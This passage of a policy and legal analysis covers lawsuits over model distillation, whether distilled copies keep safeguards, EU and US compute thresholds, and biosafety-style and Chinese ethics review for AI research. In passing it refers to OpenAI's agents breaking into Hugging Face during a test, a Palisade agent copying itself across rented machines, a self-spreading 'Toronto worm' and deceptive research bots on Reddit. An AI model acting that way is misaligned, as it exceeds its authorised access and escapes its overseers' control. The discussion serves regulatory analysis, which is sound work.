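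Tian was right that the practice is not only Chinese. Elon Musk admitted in an American court that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, according to *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, an article by a partner at the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden.

### Breach of contract

Breach of contract is the most straightforward claim. Both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. To win damages, a company must prove that the defendant agreed to these terms, broke them and caused a loss. If the account is in a false name, the company must first connect it to the defendant. It must then show what it lost, even though the defendant may have paid for every answer, and might have to prove that particular customers left for the copied model.

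The defendant may also have had no contract with the AI company. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought records of Claude's answers from data vendors. If so, SenseTime may never have agreed to any terms covering those records. Collecting damages from a company in China would also be difficult.

AI companies therefore mostly enforce their terms themselves, by closing accounts and making their models harder to distil. This may be having some effect. An anonymous source told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards had helped to delay GLM-5.5, a planned Z.AI model of about 3 trillion parameters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Z.AI did not immediately comment.

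An independent researcher who distils a hosted model would probably just lose their account. The experiment would be unauthorised if it broke the provider's terms, but the provider decides, at least at first, whether a small research model counts as a competitor.

### Copyright

To win a copyright claim over distillation, an AI company must own the copyright in its model's answers and show that the defendant copied protected expression. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) explains why both are difficult. American courts require a human author, so a model's answers generally have no copyright. Distillation also imitates how a model behaves, and copyright does not cover ideas or methods. If the answers repeated passages from a novel, the novelist could have a claim, but not the AI company.

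The first ruling on AI training by a federal appeals court, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), involved something rather like distillation. ROSS had trained a legal search engine on about 25,000 memos, each with a question and several passages from judges' opinions. Contractors wrote the memos and took many of the questions from headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law by the editors of Westlaw, a competing service. A lower court had found that the use of 2,243 headnotes infringed copyright. On 29 September, the appeals court agreed that this was not fair use, the American exception that permits some copying without permission.

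ROSS could have used the opinions, which are free, but the headnotes were easier to work from. The court wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." A company that distils a rival's model also takes an easier route to a competing product. But people wrote the headnotes, and the court distinguished generative AI from ROSS's search engine in a footnote, according to National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*. The ruling therefore helps Anthropic, whose model writes its answers, less than it helps Westlaw's editors.

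Anthropic has also benefited from the opposite argument, that training on copyrighted work can be fair use. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) reports that a court accepted this for training Claude on lawfully acquired books, but did not accept that Anthropic could download millions of books from pirate libraries and keep them. On 20 July 2026 a judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement over the pirated copies. A distiller could argue that training on answers it has paid for is no worse than training on books Anthropic has paid for. Anthropic could reply that the distiller is building a direct competitor, as ROSS did, but this matters in copyright law only if the answers are protected by copyright.

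### Trade secrets and unauthorised access

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The owner must prove that the defendant obtained or used it improperly. A model's weights easily qualify, but a distiller sees only the model's answers, which the company gives to any paying customer. American law also lets a buyer take a product apart to learn how it works.

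Sarah Tishler, the lawyer who wrote the Beck Reed Riden article, thinks a court could still find for the AI company. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. An appeals court held that collecting so much by machine could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. The case seems closer to MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges than to Alpaca's 52,000 examples. The comparison is also imperfect because the quotes came from an existing database, while a model composes each answer on request. Tishler knows of no published decision on distillation.

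The owner would also have to prove what the defendant did with the answers. Developers often use another company's model to check their own model's work, and that traffic can look just like distillation. It is harder to say whether a start-up that innocently builds on a distilled open-weight model is liable, since trade secret law can apply to someone who "had reason to know" of the wrongdoing.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond the access one was given. Violations can lead to criminal charges as well as a civil suit. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who could lawfully search a database did not break this law by searching it in exchange for a bribe. By the same reasoning, an ordinary customer who uses a model's answers for a forbidden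 purpose probably doesn't break it either.

The claim is stronger against someone the company has already banned. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that breaking a website's terms was not enough by itself, but that continuing after the owner had expressly withdrawn permission was unauthorised access. A banned company that returned under false names might fall under this rule, but the plaintiff would still have to prove who was behind the accounts.

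### Government measures in 2026

The American government has mostly used threats and export controls. On 23 July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that sanctions and the Entity List would both be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft. Foreign companies on that list need a licence to receive American technology. The government had listed nobody for distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act was still a bill in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it.

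A rule about computing power may have more effect. Since 19 November, certain overseas data centres have needed a licence to supply large amounts of advanced computing power remotely to Chinese companies. Guidance of 1 December gives some existing suppliers until 17 February 2027 to get permission. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The rule doesn't prohibit distillation, though, and Alpaca's three hours on eight processors would almost certainly be too little computing for the rule to cover.

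In January, eight Chinese government agencies encouraged distillation for industrial use but did not tell anyone to copy American models. At a meeting in July, Chinese officials defended the technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, according to an American official quoted by The Straits Times. They made no specific commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its answers.

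### Whether the copy keeps the original's safeguards

AI companies object to distillation partly because competitors benefit from their investment. Beck Reed Riden cites reported costs of more than $2 billion to develop GPT-5 and about $6 million for DeepSeek's R1, which OpenAI says was partly distilled from its models. The comparison exaggerates the saving because the first figure covers development and the second covers only the additional computation for training. Still, learning from a finished model clearly saves money. The model's owner could settle this commercial grievance by selling permission.

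Anthropic also objects on safety grounds, which a licence fee would not address. It argues that an illicitly distilled model is "unlikely to retain" the original's safeguards and may therefore spread dangerous abilities without protection.

A distilled model will probably lack some of the larger model's safeguards. A small model learns from the answers it receives, so if the developer asks only about programming, the training data contain no refusals to help with a biological weapon. The developer also does not get the classifiers that block dangerous requests to hosted models. The Alpaca group admitted that it had not designed adequate safety measures, and expected that users could get around the demo's filter once they had the weights. But Alpaca's base model was not already a safe assistant, so this case doesn't show that distillation removed any safeguards.

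A developer can also add safeguards to a distilled model, or include the larger model's refusals in the training data. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to write inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. If that is true, DeepSeek used distillation to add a restriction, though not the kind of safeguard Anthropic meant.

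Anthropic asserts that safeguards are lost but reports no test of this, and nobody seems to have measured it directly in the accused companies' models. A fair test would measure a model's dangerous skills and its refusals before and after distillation. It would also need a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on harmless text written by people, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safeguards too and researchers could otherwise wrongly attribute that effect to the larger model's answers.

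Evidence that the copies gain dangerous skills is also indirect. Anthropic says the February campaigns focused on reasoning, programming and tool use, all of which are useful for breaking into computers. Z.AI, one of the companies the agencies accused, makes GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that produced working attacks on Firefox, but that result doesn't show where the model got its ability. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor in the developers' progress, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

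The safety concern is plausible enough to justify testing distilled models, and it applies just as much when a company distils its own model. New York's legislature considered distilled models when it wrote its AI safety law, but a safety rule would have to be based on what the finished model can do and what it refuses to do, regardless of who owned the model that supplied the answers.

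## What European and American AI laws leave out

In Europe and the United States, a developer can usually distil, fine-tune or train a small model without breaking any law written for AI. The European Union's AI Act exempts most research until somebody releases or uses the result, and its heaviest duties for models apply only to those trained with an enormous amount of computation. California and New York have laws for even larger models. Most of these omissions are deliberate, because legislators did not want doctoral students to have to complete the same paperwork as large companies such as OpenAI.

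### Two exemptions for research

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets detailed rules for high-risk systems, such as programs that select job applicants. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Under the Act, a system combines a model with other parts, such as a user interface, so a model's weights and a website where people chat with it can fall under different rules. Most duties fall on the provider, who develops a system or model and releases it, or puts a system into use, under their own name. A provider can be one person and need not live in Europe.

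Two paragraphs of Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempt research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, even free of charge. Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, including use by its developer.

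A university can therefore rely on Article 2(6) for as long as it uses the system only for science. A company that plans to sell a chatbot can rely on Article 2(8) during development, but that exemption ends on the day of release.

Recital 25, in the Act's preamble, states the intention that the Act "should not undermine research and development activity", according to the text on the AI Act Explorer website. But a system does not become exempt just because a scientist uses it, so the Act still covers a commercial chatbot used in a chemistry laboratory. The recital also states that researchers should follow "recognised ethical and professional standards". Recitals are not binding, and this one names no particular standard and nobody to check it, so the wording does not create an enforceable duty to seek ethical review, although it sounds like one.

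The exemption in Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) explains that anyone who tests a high-risk system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation must either draw up a plan that meets the Act's conditions or join a regulatory sandbox, where an authority supervises the test.

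These conditions would probably not have applied to Palisade Research when it let a model copy itself across four rented machines, one of them in Finland. Palisade's agent did not belong to any of the fields on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment, education and policing. Even for listed systems, an amending law in July postponed most duties until 2 December 2027, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains.

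Which exemption applies could matter a good deal in a case like the Zurich experiment on Reddit. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and this is the rule that best fits the deception in that experiment. Switzerland is outside the EU, but if a university in the EU repeated the experiment today, its researchers could argue that Article 2(6) released them from this duty because they had built the bots solely for science. The limit on real-world testing would not clearly defeat this argument, because it belongs to Article 2(8). A court might still reject the argument because the underlying models were commercial, but the researchers would have a serious case.

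### Too wide or too narrow

Scholars disagree about whether the exemptions leave out too much or too little. In 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, Liane Colonna asked in the title of a book chapter whether the research exemption was "a mechanism for regulatory arbitrage", meaning a way to arrange an activity so that a lighter rule covers it. A company might leave a commercial project with a university partner and describe it as research until the product was nearly ready. Wernick and Meding cite Colonna in warning that partnerships with companies blur the boundary between research and commercial development, and that developers of commercial systems should not be able to avoid their duties by publishing those systems as research.

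The words "sole purpose" make this tactic difficult, because a system meant partly as a product does not qualify. A company could gain some time but not a permanent exemption. That delay still matters if an experiment does damage before release, as ROME did during training and OpenAI's agents did during testing.

Some companies use their most capable systems only for their own work. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memo from the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the Act may cover these systems too. It cites the Act's definition of putting into service, which includes a developer's own use in the EU, and its definition of an AI system, which does not require outside users. A company that gives its European staff a new coding agent has therefore arguably put that agent into service, and the Act would apply.

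This argument is harder to apply to general-purpose models, because their providers' duties begin only when they place a model on the market. But under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Companies nearly always do this, since a model is of little use to staff without an interface and tools. However, Recital 97 also exempts a company from these duties if it uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo favours the wider reading but calls the question open.

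The two readings differ on OpenAI's research model from the Hugging Face breach, which a few staff used but the company never meant to release. Pistillo's reading exempts testing before any use, but may not exempt a model already in use inside a company. The Act might therefore have applied to the research model by July, if somebody used it or its output in the EU. On the narrower reading, OpenAI had no duties under the Act for a model it did not release, however dangerous the test was.

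Pistillo also reads the exemption for science narrowly. The Act does not define scientific research, so he borrows from the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. That law defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance each year. By analogy, scientific AI research would be small, controlled and not intended to improve a company's products. He gives model organisms, the deliberately faulty models that safety researchers build, as an example that meets these conditions.

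Pistillo concedes that the analogy is limited. The particle accelerator at CERN is neither small nor a product. Small experiments can also lead to better products. Dubiński and colleagues used model organisms to examine inoculation prompting, which Anthropic applies to its commercial models. If Anthropic ran the same experiment, its lawyers and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether it was science or product development.

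### Publishing a model

Wernick and Meding, of the University of Tübingen, argue that the Act reaches many more researchers than the field realises, because researchers publish their models. Article 2(6) exempts putting a system or model into service for research, but does not mention placing it on the market. Researchers who upload a model to Hugging Face make it available to anyone in the EU, and it does not matter that they charge nothing. Major conferences encourage authors to do this. This routine practice could make a research group a provider, subject to fines of up to €15 million if it breaks the rules on high-risk systems.

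Wernick and Meding also consider several replies, including that the EU's charter of rights protects freedom of science and that the Act resembles product safety law, which concerns the output of industry. A more specific reply is that a model counts as reaching the market only if it is supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". Under EU guidance on product rules, this phrase does not cover occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists. Wernick and Meding answer that the phrase is broad and can include professional work that earns no money.

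They are probably right about a laboratory that publishes models regularly, especially one with a company as a partner. The guidance is more helpful to Kumaresan and the two volunteers who made Agaram, since releasing one free model as a personal project looks like a hobby. It is odd that a hobbyist has more legal certainty than a university, which at least has an ethics committee.

Wernick and Meding advise researchers to publish only the model, without an interface, and to state that they intend it solely for scientific research. They also advise requiring anyone who downloads it to agree to use it only for that purpose. Wang and colleagues would have a reasonable defence on these grounds for the deliberately biased medical models they put online, which they meant for study and not for treating patients. But the advice does not work well for general-purpose models, and Wernick and Meding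 do not think a disclaimer would protect someone whose model posed obvious risks to health or safety.

They also claim that the exemptions do not cover prohibited practices, so even private research on those practices could be illegal. This is hard to reconcile with Article 2(6), which exempts the systems it covers from the whole Act, including its prohibitions.

Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, also worry about uncertainty. They compare the AI Act with the EU's data protection law, which has its own special rules for science, and say those rules have often become bureaucratic hurdles. They fear that researchers will choose safer topics, that small centres without compliance staff will suffer most, and that some work will leave Europe. Moving abroad would be a kind of regulatory arbitrage, although the Act's wide reach limits what a researcher could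 gain by it.

The dispute matters less for private experiments than for published ones. On any of these readings, a researcher who fine-tunes a model, studies it alone and deletes it faces little risk under the Act. Uncertainty about publication mainly affects people who check the law first, so a cautious scientist may withhold a harmless model while someone like Kilcher uploads a worse one without hesitating.

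### Europe's two computation lines

The duties that follow publication depend partly on training compute. Under guidelines issued in July 2025 by the European Commission (2025), the EU's executive, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. This is only an indication, since a model above the threshold may be too specialised to qualify, and one below it may still qualify if it is good at many tasks.

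The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes 10²³ as typical of models with a billion parameters trained on large datasets. By the formula in the first section, such a model would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach that figure, 12 times as many as in Puro-2B's dataset. Many models with a few billion parameters therefore fall below it.

The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the provider releases the model under a free licence with its weights and other details, only the copyright policy and the summary are required. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. None of these duties requires permission before release.

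Much heavier duties apply to the most advanced models if they pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider may argue to the Commission that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold.

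The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but only if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It could not designate MegaSyn, which only proposed molecules and so was not a general-purpose model. A small chatbot that was unusually good at fraud but mediocre at everything else would also be unlikely to qualify.

Recent criticism of the 10²⁵ threshold has mostly concerned large models. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were about to cross the threshold, which was set in 2023, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite pressure from experts and governments. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for the year.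 Raising the threshold would ease the obligations of some large developers without affecting small ones.

### When changing a model brings duties

Most small experiments start from somebody else's model, so it matters when the person who changes a model becomes its provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines again use computation as the indicator, and the change must take more than a third of the computation that went into the original model.

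Someone who downloads a model may not know how much computation it took to train. According to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, anyone modifying a model with systemic risk may then use a substitute figure of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other general-purpose models, the AI Act Explorer's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²².

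Hardly any fine-tuning comes close to either figure. The further training that produced ROME took less than half the lower figure, and most of the other modifications described earlier took far less. A new provider must document only its own changes and data, unless the original model has systemic risk, in which case all the duties for such models apply.

The rule spares thousands of people who adapt models for harmless purposes, as the Commission intended. But the larger the original model, the more computation someone can use to modify it before becoming a provider. Someone could use nearly 200 times the computation that trained Puro-2B to modify a model with systemic risk and still be below the substitute figure. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. Even if the company that released the model assessed it properly, nobody would have a provider's duty to assess the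 version without safeguards.

The guidelines leave a little room for a stricter approach, because they are not binding and their one-third threshold is only indicative. The EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. But the Commission has told developers that most fine-tuning will not make them providers, so it would struggle to justify fining one who relied on that advice.

### The American laws for frontier developers

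California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York later amended its law, the RAISE Act, to resemble it. Illinois lawmakers have taken up a similar bill, SB 315. The law firm Morrison Foerster's note *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* compares the California and New York laws.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | the same |
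| Large frontier developer | annual revenue above $500 million | the same |
| Universities | no exemption | exempt when engaged in academic research |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million for each violation | $1 million at first, then $3 million |
| Status in December 2026 | in force | enforcement begins in January 2027 |

Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents. Large developers, defined by their revenue, must also publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover the company's own use of its models, which the EU left unclear. In New York, large developers must also register with a new state office and send it a summary of their assessments of internal risks every three months. A well-funded start-up that had not sold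 anything would be exempt from these extra duties, however powerful its model.

Very few developers reach even the computation threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate is right, GPT-5 fell short of it. At the prices paid for the small training runs described in the first section, that much computation would cost between $40 million and $400 million.

In California, a frontier developer is someone who has themselves used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A student who fine-tunes a frontier model therefore does not inherit a frontier developer's duties, even though the model's total computation, which includes the original training and later changes, exceeds that threshold. The result is the same in the EU for small modifications.

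New York's exemption covers accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, as well as Empire AI, a computing consortium in the state. It makes little practical difference now because hardly any university could pay for a frontier model, but universities may one day be able to afford one if training costs keep falling. A professor could then train a model without the duties that an independent researcher would have for training an identical one.

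A university is not necessarily a safer place to do this work. The Toronto team consulted university officials, but the university committee that reviewed the Zurich study could only advise. New York could have made the exemption conditional on a safety review with the power to reject projects, which would have given universities a reason to create one. As it stands, the exemption could also tempt companies to place work with academic partners, as Colonna worries the European exemption could.

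The legislature's original version of the RAISE Act, passed in 2025, also counted a model as a frontier model if it was distilled from one and the computation for the distillation cost more than $5 million. Morrison Foerster describe the amended definition solely in terms of the 10²⁶ threshold, so the clause seems to have been removed. That matters for large companies that distil their rivals' models, but small developers would have escaped the clause anyway; Stanford's Alpaca, for example, cost less than $600 in all.

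### One model measured against every line

Meta's Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model of 2023, had 7 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens. A developer who trained a model of that size today would need:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP

At the prices in the first section, this would cost between about $34,000 and $350,000, depending on the hardware. That is too much for most hobbyists, but a small company or a university group with a grant could easily afford it.

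| Line | FLOP | Compared with this model's 8.4 × 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| EU, modifying this model | 2.8 × 10²² | a third |
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | about 1.2 times as much |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | about 120 times as much |
| California and New York, frontier model | 10²⁶ | about 1,200 times as much |

The model, trained on 2 trillion tokens, falls just short of Europe's line for general-purpose models. With 2.4 trillion tokens it would cross the line, and the provider would have to publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. A regulator could call the model general-purpose even below the line, since a good model of this size can write, translate and program. The developer would be wise to prepare the summary in either case, which isn't much work right after collecting the data.

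Suppose a student fine-tunes the model on 50 million tokens. This takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁷), or 2.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. If the model counted as general-purpose, the student would have to do 13,000 times as much training to become the provider of the new version, whether the tokens contained recipes or fraudulent emails.

### What small models can already do

Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, argues that these thresholds leave serious gaps. Puri, who works at the research institute RAND, studied models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, many of which run on ordinary consumer hardware. He collected the size, creation date and test results of more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face. He averaged each model's scores on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following, then measured how large a model had to be to reach a given average.

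The required size fell at every level Puri examined. For an average score of 35%, it fell about tenfold in a year, when the best model on the leaderboard scored 52%. Developers sometimes tune models to do well on such tests, and Puri acknowledges that a high-scoring model is not always useful. He found the same trend on each test separately, which makes it less likely that one bad test produced the result.

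In the second part, he estimated how much computing power it would take to run campaigns of disinformation, targeted email fraud, voice cloning and faked images. He based the size of each campaign on a real case, such as a network of automated accounts that posted between 50,000 and 100,000 messages around the Brexit referendum. He divided the campaigns into pieces of text, sound and image, and measured the computing power needed to generate each piece. Since many details were uncertain, he repeated the calculation with different message lengths, image sizes and models. Much of the estimated range for every campaign was within the capacity of a single chip that anyone could buy without an export licence.

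These results show that the need for computing power would not stop someone from making the material, but they do not show that the campaigns would succeed. Puri writes that nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough, but he cites some evidence that they are. In one experiment, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were as politically persuasive as many larger ones, and in another, people could recognise faked faces only about 60% of the time. The Zurich draft provides similar evidence, although from larger models.

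The comparison with real campaigns also weakens Puri's case a little. The Brexit accounts ran in 2016, without a modern language model, and it is uncertain whether their posts affected the vote. If automated accounts could already produce that many posts, a small model would improve the arguments and reduce the hours of work. Those gains may be large, particularly for fraud, where each victim needs a convincing personal message. But Puri did not measure them, and he notes that reports of actual attacks rarely name the model.

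He also defines a small model differently from the law. He counts parameters because they largely determine what hardware a user needs, whereas the legal thresholds are based on training computation. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 27 times Europe's threshold for general-purpose models. Its developer might have spent millions of dollars on it and have duties under the AI Act. Someone who downloads the model and uses it for fraud is not a provider under the Act, but is already breaking fraud law.

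### Why lawmakers set the lines high

Defenders of the thresholds can reply that the thresholds serve a different purpose. The European Commission describes systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models. A regulator can use a high threshold to identify the few developers that should look for dangers nobody has seen before, and can do so early, because a company knows roughly how much computation it will use before it starts. Heim and Pilz's argument about proliferation supports this approach, since the largest developers usually reach each new capability first.

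High thresholds also protect people whose work carries little risk. Agaram's three makers had no lawyers, and a full assessment of systemic risk could have cost more than building the model. The European Commission defends the one-third rule by arguing that most developers should be able to build on existing models without an excessive burden.

Puri's own measurements are the best evidence for this defence. He measured the computing needs of five ordinary tasks, including protein research, transcription of customer calls and object recognition for self-driving cars. Each needed more computing power than any of the harmful campaigns. Someone could generate hundreds of millions of fake posts or images with the computation used for a single biomedical experiment. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop that experiment. Puri accepts this and does not propose simply lowering the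 thresholds.

Instead he considers testing models for dangerous abilities, using AI for defence, marking AI-generated material and helping the public to resist deception, and he finds problems with each. For unreviewed experiments, the most serious problem with testing is that somebody has to submit the model. A company that wants customers may do so, but a person with a graphics card who wants to harm someone will not. Someone who controls the weights can also remove a filter or stop the model from marking its output.

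The defence is weaker where new risks do not come from the largest models, as with the specialised virus models that Heim and Pilz treat as an exception. The Toronto worm is another example. Guan and colleagues did no training, so their experiment counts as zero FLOP under these laws, and even much lower thresholds would not cover it.

High thresholds are therefore a sensible way to decide who must look for unknown dangers, but they are poor evidence that everyone else is safe. Legislators could keep them and add narrow rules, covering models of any size, for particular activities such as releasing a self-spreading program. Some campaigners have drafted a treaty with far lower limits on computation, even though these would hinder ordinary research.

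## Requiring permission first: biosafety committees, China's ethics review and a draft treaty

European and American AI laws rarely require permission before training a model. For nearly 50 years, American biologists have needed a committee's approval for some experiments, and China has required ethics review for some AI research since 2023. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, has drafted a treaty under which American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve every sizeable training run in the countries that joined.

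### How an American biosafety committee works

An Institutional Biosafety Committee is a group at a university, hospital or company that must approve certain biological experiments before they start. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, first issued the rules in the 1970s, when scientists had just learned to move genes from one organism to another. The rules still mainly cover genetically modified material.

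A scientist who wants to add a gene to a virus starts with the virus's risk group, a number from 1 to 4 that reflects how ill it makes people, how easily it spreads and whether doctors can treat or prevent the disease. She then proposes a biosafety level, also from 1 to 4, which describes the laboratory. At level 1 students can work at an open bench, while at level 4 staff may wear sealed suits with their own air supply. The two numbers can differ because a procedure that sprays droplets into the air is riskier than one that keeps the same virus in a closed tube. The biosafety committee makes its own assessment and can require stricter containment or reject the experiment.

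NIH enforces the rules by making them a condition of its grants, and it can suspend or end a university's funding for breaking them. This is a serious threat because few universities could replace the money, but it doesn't affect companies or hobbyists without NIH grants.

### NIH's draft of August 2026

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, contains a draft policy that would replace these rules six months after NIH issues a final version. The agency wants to extend review to toxins, prions and natural germs that cause human disease, and to reduce paperwork for low-risk research. Riskier experiments would need approval from more people.

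| Who must approve | Examples |
|---|---|
| NIH and the institution's committee | New agents with no established classification; first requests to use weaker containment for germs in risk groups 3 and 4 |
| The full committee | Natural germs in risk groups 3 and 4; many genetically modified viruses and cells; the most dangerous toxins |
| One member or a small subgroup | Natural germs in risk group 2; well-understood cell lines; minor changes to approved projects |

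A committee would need at least five members, two of them outsiders who represent the surrounding community, and members could not review their own projects. It would have to publish its minutes, and its approval would last for three years at most. Researchers would need its consent before any change that might affect the risk. The Zurich committee had no such power over the Reddit experiment. But the scientist in charge would judge first whether a change mattered, so a team could still decide on its own, as the Zurich group did, that it needed no new review.

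NIH would also require institutions to report serious incidents within 24 hours and send a full account within 30 days. At biosafety levels 3 and 4, they would have to report equipment failures that might have released something, even if the backup system worked. Institutions could report near misses confidentially to a new data centre, and NIH could not use those reports against them unless a germ had escaped or infected someone. This protection is sensible because people who fear punishment tend not to report small failures, which are often the best warning of large ones.

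If an institution broke the policy, NIH could add conditions to a grant, end it, or take the breach into account in later funding decisions. The policy would cover every relevant experiment at an institution that receives any NIH money, including experiments funded by others. One careless laboratory could therefore cause others at the institution to lose their grants, which gives administrators a good reason to watch it. NIH would only encourage everyone else to comply, and it asked the public how to encourage them.

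### Biosafety rules applied to AI

An AI committee could copy the tiers almost unchanged. One member might approve an ordinary fine-tuning project in an afternoon, while a plan to build a self-spreading program would go to the full committee.

The draft also offers a way to assess an organism that does not exist yet. NIH would have reviewers start from the risk of the parent organism and consider how the modification might change it. If an organism combined genetic material from several sources, they would start from the source in the highest risk group and assume that every sequence worked as it had in its original host. An AI committee could likewise start from what the base model can do, add the effect of any tools, and assume that fine-tuning has removed the safeguards until a test shows otherwise. A committee using this method would not have foreseen emergent misalignment, but it would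 have known to spend more time on an experiment with GLM-5.3 than on one with a half-billion-parameter model.

A reporting rule like NIH's might have helped at OpenAI. The company would have had to tell an outside authority about the compromised software server within a day, several days before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The report alone would not have stopped the test, but someone without a stake in it could have asked why OpenAI was about to resume it.

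Other parts of the system would transfer badly to AI. Risk groups are based on long experience of how diseases behave in people, and nobody has a comparable record for models, whose abilities change with every release. NIH's draft also covers only laboratory work and excludes the deliberate release of organisms. An AI committee would need power over release too, since most models leave the laboratory by being published. Finally, a regulator that relies on grants has little power over people who can train a model for a few thousand dollars of their own money, and Kilcher had no grant when he released GPT-4chan.

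### China's ethics committees

China's system covers companies as well as universities, whether or not a grant funds the work. The science ministry and nine other bodies issued the general rules, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (Trial Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review, 2023). Researchers need a review if they use laboratory animals or study people, including through surveys, observation or personal data. They also need one for other work that may create ethical risks for health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. American ethics boards have no equivalent of this last category, which could include a project that only trained a model on published text.

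In China, each organisation is responsible for reviewing its own work, and one that does AI research in an ethically sensitive area must set up a committee. *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* (Zhou, Sun and Zhou, 2024), a commentary in a Chinese medical ethics journal, notes that people who belong to no institution can apply to have a committee review their work. Independent researchers in China therefore have a committee they can ask for review, unlike Kilcher or the makers of Agaram.

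In China, the riskiest work needs a review by outside experts as well as by the organisation's own committee. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, has published an English version of the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*. Its introduction lists AI models that can manipulate public opinion alongside genetic engineering of human germ cells and brain implants. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* identifies three kinds of AI work that require the outside review: systems that can mobilise public opinion, highly autonomous decision-making, and close integration of people with machines. A Chinese team repeating the Zurich experiment might well need both reviews, since it would be building a system to change people's political opinions.

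### The Chinese measures for AI

In spring 2026, ten Chinese government departments issued separate trial measures for AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's official explanation, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), describes the 2023 measures as the general rules on which the new ones build. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that reviewers should concentrate on human well-being, fairness, and whether people can control and trust the system. They should also examine details such as how developers chose their training data.

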